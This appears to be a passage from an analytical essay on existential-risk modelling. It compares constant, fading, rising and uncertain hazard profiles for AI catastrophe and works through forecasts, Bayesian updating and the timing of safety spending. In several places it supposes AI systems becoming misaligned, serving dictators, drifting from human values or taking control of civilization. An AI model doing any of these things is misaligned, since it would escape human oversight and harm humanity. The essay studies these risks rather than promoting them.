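| 0.1% | 10 | 3.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 39 | 0.67 |

To show why the duration of a risk matters, Thorstad imagines a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long and happy life ahead if they survive. They should spend a lot on staying alive until Monday. If the same daily risk lasts a year, they will almost certainly die whatever they do today, so they have more reason to enjoy themselves now than to spend on safety.

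Even a very small constant risk makes an extremely long future very unlikely. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, gives the example of a 0.001 percent risk per thousand years, which leaves about a 0.0045 percent chance of surviving a billion years. Anyone who expects humanity to last that long must think that the risk will fall almost to zero.

Thorstad thinks the usual arguments for such a fall are weak. People who think the risk is high blame powerful new technology, but future technology will be more powerful still, which suggests that the risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but neither explained in much detail how that would happen or how much it would help. For instance, if greater unity led a country with 5 percent of the world's people to care about everyone, reducing the risk would become at most twenty times as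 important to it, while a fall from 10 to 0.01 percent is a thousandfold. This comparison is only suggestive, because a country that cared twenty times as much might reduce the risk by more or less than twentyfold. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but these were never a large part of the risk, and colonists on Mars would be unlikely to stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth. Thorstad also doubts that economic growth would be enough.

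He does not assess the argument that matters most for AGI, which is that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage all the other risks. He raises this possibility in a footnote but says the question is too large for the paper. His case against a fall in risk therefore applies only to the other routes to safety.

### A constant rate as an average

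In a discussion on the EA Forum, Thorstad defended a constant rate as a rough average across all centuries, which he thought was reasonable if the risk doesn't vary much. The formulas support this. If the risk alternates between 5 and 15 percent from one century to the next, the future is worth 9.1 centuries when the first century has the lower risk and 8.6 when it has the higher risk, compared with 9 at a constant 10 percent.

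He also warned that using the average risk per century is misleading when the risk varies a lot. Early risk reduces the value of the future more than late risk does, so the average would greatly overvalue a future that begins with a time of perils. Suppose the risk is 20 percent per century for a thousand years and 0.01 percent per century forever after. The average over all centuries is almost exactly 0.01 percent, which would make the future worth about 10,000 centuries. But humanity has only an 11 percent chance of surviving the first thousand years, so the future is worth about 1,080 centuries.

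Using this century's risk as the average for all centuries can cause a much larger error in the other direction, such as using nine centuries in place of nine thousand. The mistake is easy to make. Thorstad's forum version of the paper defined pessimism as a belief in high "per-century" risk and cited Ord's one in six as an example. A reader objected that Ord's figure covers only the next hundred years, and Thorstad agreed that the wording was a bit misleading. He had first defined pessimism as a view about this century, but changed the definition because he had to mention constant risk so often that the text became clumsy. The published paper returns to the first definition.

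Ord, whose model this is, told Fitch that humanity has never been in a more dangerous period and, he believes, never will be again.

### Reasons to think the danger from AI will end

The risk from AI was practically zero in 1926, so anyone who puts it at ten percent for the coming century must accept that it can rise enormously in a hundred years. One could still argue that such changes are rare and that the new level will last. But AI can change a great deal within a few years, or within months in Gan's main scenario. If the risk were constant, the AI models of 2026 would be as dangerous as those of 2126, which hardly anyone believes.

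The transition to superhuman AI may also happen only once. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post critical of Thorstad, starts from the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change that assumed a 0.1 percent chance of extinction a year. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 percent chance of surviving a century, which seems plausible, but less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten thousand years, which seems far too low. If superintelligence proves impossible to build, or if people build it and survive, much of the danger may be over, as with any step risk. The post concedes that some risk might persist unless a benign superintelligence gained a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

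Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician who also thinks most AI risk comes from the transition, compares the transition to raising a sail on a boat. Raising the sail carries a 50 percent risk of falling overboard, and there is almost no other danger, but nobody knows in which century the crew will try. He assumes a one in three chance of an attempt in the next century, and a lower chance in each later century if the crew still hasn't tried. The risk in the first century is then about 17 percent. For people who survive that long, the risk is 10 percent in the second century and 1.3 percent in the tenth, since the sail may already be up. The total risk is 42 percent over ten centuries and can never exceed 50 percent. A constant risk of 17 percent per century would give a total of 84 percent over the same period.

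In reply, a commenter called titotal compared AI with nuclear weapons and asked why AI couldn't leave a lasting risk of around 1 percent. Cotton-Barratt agreed that it might, and that humanity would then be unlikely to have a very large future. At 1 percent per century, the future is worth 99 centuries, far more than at 10 percent and far less than at 0.01 percent.

If the transition to AGI goes well, AI could help defend people against later dangers. Carl Shulman, who co-wrote a report on how AGI could lock in values and institutions, made this argument in a 2022 comment quoted on the EA Forum's *Time of perils* page. He expects the rate of extinction to approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He thinks cheap detection and sterilization would stop engineered diseases, aligned AI would block misaligned AI, and AI police could enforce treaties against weapons of mass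 destruction for billions of years.

Another commenter doubted that aligned AI could reliably stop every hostile actor from using misaligned AI, and guessed that the risk from this alone might be 1 to 5 percent per century. Shulman replied that a rogue AI is dangerous today because it could multiply explosively by using idle resources. Once trillions of aligned systems were using those resources, a new rogue AI would have no room to grow and no special advantage. He put the remaining risk at about one in a million per century, excluding possibilities such as someone shutting down a simulation we live in.

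This argument gives good reason to think the hazard could become very low, but much weaker reason to think it will, because that would require the first dominant systems to be trustworthy and to stay in charge of policing and the military. If they were subtly misaligned, or obeyed a small group, the defenses would make the catastrophe permanent.

The defenses would also have to cover more than AI. Ord puts total existential risk at one in six and the risk from AI at one in ten, which leaves about 7.4 percent for everything else. If the danger from AI vanished after this century and the other risks stayed at that level, people who reached the next century would have a future worth only about 12.5 centuries. The risk from AI could therefore be temporary even if existential risk as a whole persisted.

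In a comment on the forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, asked what could plausibly cause a 10 percent risk in every century for the rest of time. He expected civilization to eventually reach technological maturity, when it would have nearly every physically possible capability. It could then defend against every known danger without worrying about surprises from new inventions. A lasting 10 percent risk would require a threat with no defense, or one so expensive to defend against that nobody would pay. His example was vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the basic state of space that would destroy everything in its path. He gave such a threat about a 20 percent chance of existing, and took that as an upper limit on the long-term risk.

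Dai's question is very hard to answer for AI risk. People build AI, so they could in principle learn to prevent a rogue one. But humanity has to reach maturity first. If that took twenty centuries with a 10 percent risk in each, the chance of getting there would be about 12 percent.

A permanent loss of control can't happen twice, but the hazard rate already accounts for that, so it is no reason to think that people who get through one century would be safer in the next.

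### Reasons to think it will last

Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice*, by David Bernard, lists 18 premises that may be needed to show that aligned AI would end the time of perils and lead to an enormously valuable future. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 percent chance of being true, the argument would have a 0.56 percent chance of succeeding. Bernard warns that the premises are correlated and that the calculation is only an illustration.

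Many of the premises concern the value of the future, such as whether animals would suffer in it. Five matter most for the timing of the risk: AI must be able to solve the other existential risks, stop misaligned AI, stay aligned indefinitely and never serve bad actors, and there must be no dangers that it fails to foresee. On the same assumptions, these five have a 24 percent chance of all being true, or 3 percent if each is 50 percent likely. A lasting hazard is therefore quite possible, but this falls far short of refuting Shulman.

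Keeping AI systems aligned is hard partly because companies keep replacing them. If they do so every year and each replacement has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of control, the risk is almost 10 percent per century. It stays that high only if the hundredth replacement is as dangerous as the first. If each replacement were 10 percent less dangerous than the one before, the total risk over all time would be only about 1 percent. Repeated replacement therefore creates a constant risk only if new systems become harder to align about as fast as alignment methods improve.

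Hostile actors are a harder problem. An AI that does whatever its developers intend will do the same for terrorists or a dictator. The post that Shulman was answering argued that old threats remain, people keep inventing new ones, and dangerous technology becomes cheaper and easier to get. Its author thought that even an AI that was aligned at first might need guarding forever, as nuclear weapons do, and estimated that humanity could expect to last another 8,200 years, which is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.2 percent per century. Shulman's AI police could keep the risk lower, but they would have to watch everyone able to build a dangerous system. Bernard asks what freedoms people would have to give up for this and when they would refuse.

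People could also lose their influence slowly, by handing over decisions in business, government and war until they can no longer take them back. Bernard comes closest to this with "value drift", in which an AI's goals move away from humanity's. Such a loss might take generations and have no clear date, so a safe first decade with AGI would be little reassurance. But the hazard still wouldn't be constant, because it would presumably start low and grow as people handed over more decisions, unless they found a lasting way to keep control.

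Later technologies could bring new step risks. In the forum discussion, Thorstad observed that humanity will invent more destructive technologies and have more reckless leaders. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to any pattern of risk, including several "great filters", periods of unusually high risk with safer eras between them. He calculates that, with his settings and a constant value per year, lowering the risk by a ten-thousandth of its level for five years is worth about 18 times as much with one filter as under constant risk. Adding a second filter lowers the value by only about a fifth.

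An endless series of filters would make a much bigger difference. Suppose that once every thousand years, starting this century, a new technology brings a 10 percent risk for one century, and the risk in every other century is 0.01 percent. The future is then worth about 89 centuries, compared with 98 under a constant risk equal to the average, about 1 percent per century. So over the very long run, recurring filters can look much like a constant risk, even though nine in ten centuries have almost no risk.

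### What is left of the constant rate

A constant risk of ten percent per century fails as a literal forecast for AI. Even the arguments for a lasting danger imply that the risk will change as systems improve, defenses spread or people hand over control. These arguments don't show whether the risk will be higher or lower in the next century than in this one, but it is very unlikely to be the same.

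A constant rate is still useful as a simplifying assumption. Thorstad calls the model's assumptions restrictive, and in the forum version he called many of them patently untrue. He uses them to show what follows if a high risk never falls, so the possibility that it may fall doesn't refute his result. But anyone who applies the result to AI has to argue separately for the constant rate. One can check how much the assumption matters by trying another time profile while keeping the risk for the next hundred years at ten percent. The value of reducing that risk can change a thousandfold.

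A constant rate is harder to dismiss as a long-run average. An average of ten percent forever would need something like the undefendable threat Dai described, but a long series of new technologies could produce an average of around one percent. Such an average would be an estimate of existential risk from all causes, though, and nobody could get it from a forecast about AI in this century.

Using one average risk also hides uncertainty about which future will happen. *Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 to 10 percent chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. If we use the lower figure and assume that risk would then be 0.01 percent per century after the present one, and a constant 10 percent otherwise, the expected value of the future is 0.05 × 9,000 + 0.95 × 9, or about 459 centuries. Almost all of that value comes from the less likely case, so even someone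 who thinks a constant high risk is very probably right should not use that assumption alone to value the future.

Thorstad had accepted in the forum discussion that even a small chance of a time of perils could have this effect, but he insisted that the chance must be supported by an argument. Without one, he would give less than one in a million to the idea that a risk which has recently risen will soon almost disappear and never return. That seems far too low for AI, given the arguments of Shulman and Cotton-Barratt, which his paper set aside. He is more convincing when he says that a fall in risk that lasts only a few centuries adds much less to the value of the future than a permanent one.

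## What one headline figure implies under different time profiles

Two forecasters who agree on a ten percent risk over the next hundred years can still disagree about the next decade, the second century and everything after that. Here are five time profiles that all give ten percent for the next hundred years:

- Constant: the hazard never changes.
- Fading: the hazard is highest today and falls by 63 percent every ten years.
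- Twenty dangerous years: the hazard is zero for five years, steady for the next twenty and zero after that.
- Rising: the hazard starts at zero and grows in a straight line, as in Growiec and Prettner's simplest case.
- Unknown rate: the hazard is constant, but the forecaster thinks it equally likely to be 20 percent per century and zero.

The calculation for the fading profile goes like this:

1. The hazard in year t is h₀e^(−t/10), so the cumulative hazard up to year t is 10h₀(1 − e^(−t/10)).
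2. Over a hundred years this has to equal −ln(0.9), or 0.1054. The bracket is almost exactly 1 by then, so h₀ is 0.01054 a year, ten times the constant rate.
3. The first decade has a cumulative hazard of 0.1054 × (1 − e^(−1)), or 0.0666, which is a risk of 6.4 percent.
4. The hundred years from year 10 to year 110 have a cumulative hazard of 0.1054 × (e^(−1) − e^(−11)), or 0.0388, which is a risk of 3.8 percent.

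The table gives the same results for all five. The second and third columns show the risk for people who reach the start of the period.

| Profile | First decade | Years 10 to 110 | Second century | Thousand years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.05% | 10% | 10% | 65% |
| Fading | 6.4% | 3.8% | almost 0 | 10% |
| Twenty dangerous years | 2.6% | 7.6% | 0 | 10% |
| Rising | 0.1% | 11.9% | 27% | 99.997% |
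| Unknown rate | 1.1% | 9.9% | 8.9% | 45% |

The risk in the first decade varies by a factor of about sixty, and more extreme profiles are easy to find. *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains*, a forum post by someone with a background in insurance, takes Ord's ten percent estimate for AI and assumes that the hazard doubles every five years. Half of the century's cumulative hazard then falls in the last five years, and the risk in the first decade is about one in three million. The post offers the doubling only as a demonstration, but it rightly notes that every model of existential risk makes an assumption about timing, usually an unstated one.

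### Learning from survival when the rate is unknown

If the rate is constant but unknown, the forecast for the next century falls from 10 to 8.9 percent after one safe century. Suppose that half of a thousand worlds are safe and half have a risk of 20 percent per century. After a century, all 500 safe worlds remain but only 400 of the dangerous ones, so a surviving world is more likely to be safe.

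After ten centuries, only about 54 dangerous worlds are left, and the forecast has fallen to 1.9 percent. It falls because survivors are increasingly likely to be living in a world that was safe all along, not because any world has become safer.

*A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, another forum post, shows how much this can matter. It criticizes people who treat an expert's 1 percent chance of nuclear war in the next year as a fixed annual risk, like the odds of a coin toss, which gives a 63 percent chance of war within a century. The expert is unsure of the true rate and would presumably lower the estimate after fifty years of peace, whereas a coin's odds are known and a long run of heads is no reason to revise them. With a deliberately high estimate of 5 percent a year, the coin-toss method gives a 0.6 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war for a century, while a model that is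 updated after each year without war gives 17 percent. With more realistic inputs, switching to the updated model lowers the chance of war within a century from 76 to 57 percent.

Toby Ord generalizes the point in *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023). The Lindy effect is the tendency of things that have already lasted a long time to last a long time more. Ord shows that it arises even with a constant hazard if we are unsure what the hazard is, although people often assume that it requires a falling one.

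How fast the forecast falls depends on the range of rates the forecaster initially considered. One commenter in *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a discussion of Muñoz Morán's report, suggested starting by treating every risk per century from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. The forecast is then one half for the first century, one third for the second and 1/(n+1) for the nth, assuming survival until then. The chance of surviving ten centuries is 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 1,024 if the risk were known to be one half in every century.

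That starting point is far too pessimistic for a ten percent headline, but a similar formula can fit it. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result by Sozou about rewards that might be lost while someone waits for them, such as food that an animal has stored and another might steal. If the rate of loss is constant but unknown, the chance that the reward is still there after time t can take the form

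S(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

Sozou's formula applies when higher rates are exponentially less likely than lower ones, with an average of k. Setting k to 1/900 a year gives a 10 percent risk over a hundred years and a 53 percent risk over a thousand, which is between the 45 and 65 percent in the table. The differences grow over longer periods. The chance of surviving ten thousand years is 50 percent if the rate is either zero or 20 percent per century, 8 percent with Sozou's formula, and about 1 in 38,000 if the rate is known to be 10 percent per century.

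The blogger Dynomight concludes that 62 years without a nuclear war should modestly lower our estimate of the annual risk, despite the objection that survival can't be evidence because nobody would be around to notice the alternative. On this view, the update depends on how uncertain we were about the rate to begin with. The example of the thousand worlds supports this conclusion, because people are still alive in a larger share of the safe worlds than of the dangerous ones.

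A bigger problem with applying these calculations to AI is that they all assume a constant rate, which a commenter on the nuclear post thought unreasonable over long periods. People could learn little about AGI's dangers from surviving another century without it, just as they can learn little from having survived the past 200,000 years.

### What a forecaster should say in ten years

Suppose no catastrophe has happened by 2036. The "years 10 to 110" column in the table shows the probability each forecaster should then give for the next hundred years, if nothing else has changed their mind. A forecaster who assumed a constant hazard should still say ten percent, and one who treated the rate as unknown should say 9.9 percent, which will look like the same answer.

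After ten years without a catastrophe, people who expected the risk to fall over time should lower their estimate to 3.8 percent, while those who expected it to rise should raise theirs to 11.9 percent. A higher estimate therefore doesn't always reflect new evidence.

If the danger is confined to a twenty-year period, the forecast should stay at ten percent for the first five years, because the whole period is still ahead and inside the window. It should then fall to 7.6 percent after ten years, 5.1 percent after fifteen and zero after twenty-five. For the first five years, a forecaster who held this view would give the same headline figure as one who believed in a constant risk.

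A step risk with an uncertain date can produce almost the same figure. If AGI were certain to arrive between 2031 and 2051, with every date equally likely, and carried a ten percent risk of immediate catastrophe, the average forecast in 2036 would be 7.7 percent. As with Lifland's estimates, though, a forecaster who knows whether AGI has arrived should not give the average.

### How much a quiet decade should change anyone's mind

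A decade without a catastrophe favors the time profiles under which it was more likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two profiles after the decade equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of such a decade under the two profiles.

The fading profile gives a quiet decade a 93.6 percent chance and the constant profile gives it 98.95 percent. Someone who starts out undecided between the two should finish with a probability for fading of

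0.936 / (0.936 + 0.9895) = 0.486

Ten safe years reduce the probability of the fading profile from 50 percent to 48.6 percent. The rising profile differs most from the fading one, with a 99.9 percent chance of a safe decade, but even when the two are compared, the probability of the fading profile falls only to 48.4 percent. Someone who began with 20 percent credence in each of the five profiles would end the safe decade with between 19.1 and 20.4 percent in each.

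A quiet first decade would do little to distinguish any two profiles. If the total risk for the century is ten percent, the risk in the first decade can't exceed ten percent, so every profile gives a quiet decade at least a 90 percent chance. The likelihood ratio between two profiles is therefore at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, which would move a person undecided between them from 50 to at most 52.6 percent.

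Surviving a full century doesn't help distinguish the five profiles, because each was constructed to give exactly a 90 percent chance of a quiet century. Any shifts in their probabilities during the century cancel out by its end. The profiles start to separate again only in the second century. A constant hazard gives each further quiet century a 90 percent chance, while a danger that has passed gives it nearly 100 percent. Starting from even odds, it would take about 22 more safe centuries to reach odds of ten to one in favor of a temporary danger.

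*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* reaches a similar conclusion using the economist Charles Manski's idea of partial identification, in which data narrow an unknown quantity to a range without fixing its value. A history of AI without a catastrophe is consistent with a very wide range of risks, and each forecaster's choice within that range comes from prior assumptions.

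A hazard's time profile is much easier to find when the event can happen many times. Ord had suggested that AI agents have a constant hazard of failing as they work through a task, but in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he reports that the hazard probably declines as the task continues. Researchers can study this by giving agents many tasks and recording when they fail. They can't do the same for an AGI catastrophe, because humanity gets only one attempt at surviving AGI.

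Forecasters in 2036 will know not only that they have survived, but also whether AGI has arrived, how it has behaved and whether its developers ever temporarily lost control of it. Five uneventful years with AGI would be much stronger evidence that the danger is temporary than ten uneventful years without it.

### Three models of collapse within a thousand years

In a 2026 preprint, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez tested how much the choice of profile matters with a full statistical model. The preprint asks for the probability that civilization suffers an unrecoverable collapse, from any cause, within a thousand years. Sepulveda-Jimenez calls the question "deliberately ill-posed", and answers it with three different models of the hazard:

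- A time-of-perils model, in which a dangerous period gives way to a safer one.
- A Markov chain, in which civilization moves at random between states, and several dangers compete to end it. Hospitals use similar models in which a patient can go back and forth between healthy and sick until death. For civilization, a sick state might be a war between great powers that makes other disasters more likely.
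- A causal model, in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop over time.

The rates in these models are mostly unknown, so Sepulveda-Jimenez began with a range of plausible values for each. A shared factor links the rates, so a world with one high rate is likely to have others. Only the natural rate has direct evidence behind it, and Sepulveda-Jimenez took it from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' work on humanity's long survival. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updated the ranges using forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The method, partial pooling, treats each group's forecasts as partly independent and partly reflecting something common to all groups. Leaving out one group at a time shows how much the answer depends on each.

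The median probability of collapse ranged from about 1 percent to about 49 percent across models. This spread was wider than the uncertainty within any single model, and almost all of it came from the choice of model structure. Sepulveda-Jimenez concludes that a single figure for such a long period reflects the modeler's assumptions and is not a measurement.

The same forecast can imply very different long-run risks depending on how the hazard changes over time, and the forecast alone gives no reason to prefer one time profile over another. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 1 percent for human extinction from any cause by 2100. Over the thousand years from 2022, that implies a total risk of 1 percent if all the danger comes before 2100, 12 percent if the hazard is constant, and 81 percent if it rises linearly from zero.

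The range of 1 to 49 percent may still exaggerate how much the hazard's shape matters. The preprint labels the lowest figure "post-alignment", which suggests that it applies to a future where people have learned to align AI. The highest figure comes from the causal model with no such intervention. Part of the gap would then come from the lowest figure's assumption that alignment has been solved, rather than from the hazard's shape.

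The tournament's forecasts also barely changed the results once Sepulveda-Jimenez added a parameter, κ, for how extinction forecasts relate to the risk of irreversible collapse. The model needs κ because the forecasts are about extinction, whereas people could survive such a collapse, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. A forecaster could give 1 percent for extinction and 10 percent for collapse without contradiction. Nobody knows the value of κ, and if the two risks are only loosely related, a low forecast of extinction is compatible with a high risk of collapse.

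Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 7 of the 163 participants who estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 put it at exactly zero. A model that works with the logarithms of rates, like Sepulveda-Jimenez's, cannot use these forecasts directly, because zero has no logarithm. A probability of zero is also hard to defend as a belief, since no evidence could change it.

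The assumption that a collapse is "unrecoverable" also matters a great deal. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, 2026) simulated ten possible futures over a thousand years in which civilization can collapse and recover. Across these futures, civilization was technologically active for about 38 to 100 percent of its lifespan. How fast people used up resources and how much survived each collapse affected the results most consistently. A model that treats every collapse as final leaves out how much survives.

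### When to spend on safety

The time profile matters even to people who care only about the next hundred years, because it determines how quickly a safety measure has to work. The table compares a measure that starts immediately and halves the hazard for ten years with one that takes ten years to develop and then halves the hazard for the rest of the century. It shows how many percentage points each takes off the ten percent risk.

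| Profile | Halve the hazard in the first decade | Halve it from year 10 to year 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Fading | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Twenty dangerous years | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Rising | 0.05 | 4.8 |
| Unknown rate | 0.4 | 4.2 |

If the danger is fading, ten years of protection now are worth more than ninety years later. If it is rising, protection for the next ten years is almost useless, and the money would be better spent on research that takes decades. Someone unsure of the profile has good reason to do some of both, but the immediate protection can't wait for evidence about the profile, because a decade without a catastrophe would provide very little.

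The forum post on Markov chains suggests timing safety measures for the years of peak risk. This works only if people know when the peak will be. A funder who assumed that the hazard doubles every five years would save nearly all its money for the 2110s, which would be far too late if AGI arrived in the 2030s.

The value of a measure also depends on how long its effect lasts. In Muñoz Morán's time-of-perils scenario, with a constant value per year, a reduction in risk that lasts fifty years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts five. Extending the reduction from fifty years to five hundred only a little more than doubles its value, because most of the extra years are safe anyway. Under constant risk, the same extension multiplies the value by more than six. He suspects that few measures have effects that last more than fifty years, partly because politics and technology change.

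### Whether delay helps

Whether it helps to postpone AGI depends on what would end the danger. Take the twenty dangerous years, starting in year 5, and suppose that people delay the start by ten years:

- If the danger lasts twenty years whenever it begins, it now runs from year 15 to year 35. The first decade becomes safe, but the risk over the century is still ten percent.
- If something unrelated to AGI ends the danger in year 25, only ten dangerous years are left, and the risk falls to 5.1 percent.

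If progress in AI itself ends the danger, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument for speed applies, and getting through the dangerous period in ten years at the same yearly hazard would also cut the risk to 5.1 percent. But Gan's model shows that the yearly hazard may change when developers hurry.

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, examines the same choice for biology, where he expects the yearly risk to jump once more people can engineer viruses. Faster science would bring that jump forward. If advanced AI later provides a defense, and its arrival doesn't depend on the pace of science, faster science adds dangerous years. But if the defense also comes from science, there is a case for what Clancy calls "racing to safety".

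His answer depends heavily on whose forecasts he uses. By his estimate, the tournament's experts put the annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters did. With the experts' numbers, one version of his model implies that faster science is a bad idea if the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of present welfare. The future would have to be worth vastly more than that for the superforecasters' numbers to give the same result.

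### How much later centuries count

The profiles differ most in the value they imply for the distant future. In the next table, every completed century has the same value, as Thorstad assumes. The table also includes a risk of 0.01 percent per century from everything other than AI, because otherwise a future without AI risk would last forever and have infinite value. Both columns are in centuries.

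| Profile | Value of the future | Gain from cutting AI risk by a tenth this century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9 | 0.1 |
| Fading | 9,000 | 100 |
| Twenty dangerous years | 9,000 | 100 |
| Rising | 2.2 | 0.025 |
| Unknown rate | 5,000 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, the future is worth 5,000 centuries under an unknown rate, yet cutting this century's risk is worth only half as much as under a constant rate. Nearly all of those centuries come from worlds where AI was never dangerous, which have no AI risk to cut. In the dangerous worlds, the risk returns to its full level in the next century, so a temporary reduction adds very little. Permanently removing the danger would be worth about 5,000 centuries.

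A large expected future is therefore not enough to justify spending to reduce this century's risk. The spending also has to determine whether humanity reaches that future, as it does when the danger is temporary.

Thorstad showed that the risk also has to fall very far. In Muñoz Morán's scenario of exponentially decaying risk, a five-year reduction is worth only about 5 percent more than under constant risk, so forecasting that the risk will decline isn't enough.

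Commenters on his report thought his time-of-perils scenario was also too pessimistic about how far the risk would eventually fall. The scenario assumed a lasting risk of 1 in 10,000 a year after the dangerous period, and one commenter found it implausible that a civilization that had already lasted two million years would still face that risk. The suggested remedy was to treat the lasting risk as unknown too, so that each safe century would lower the estimate.
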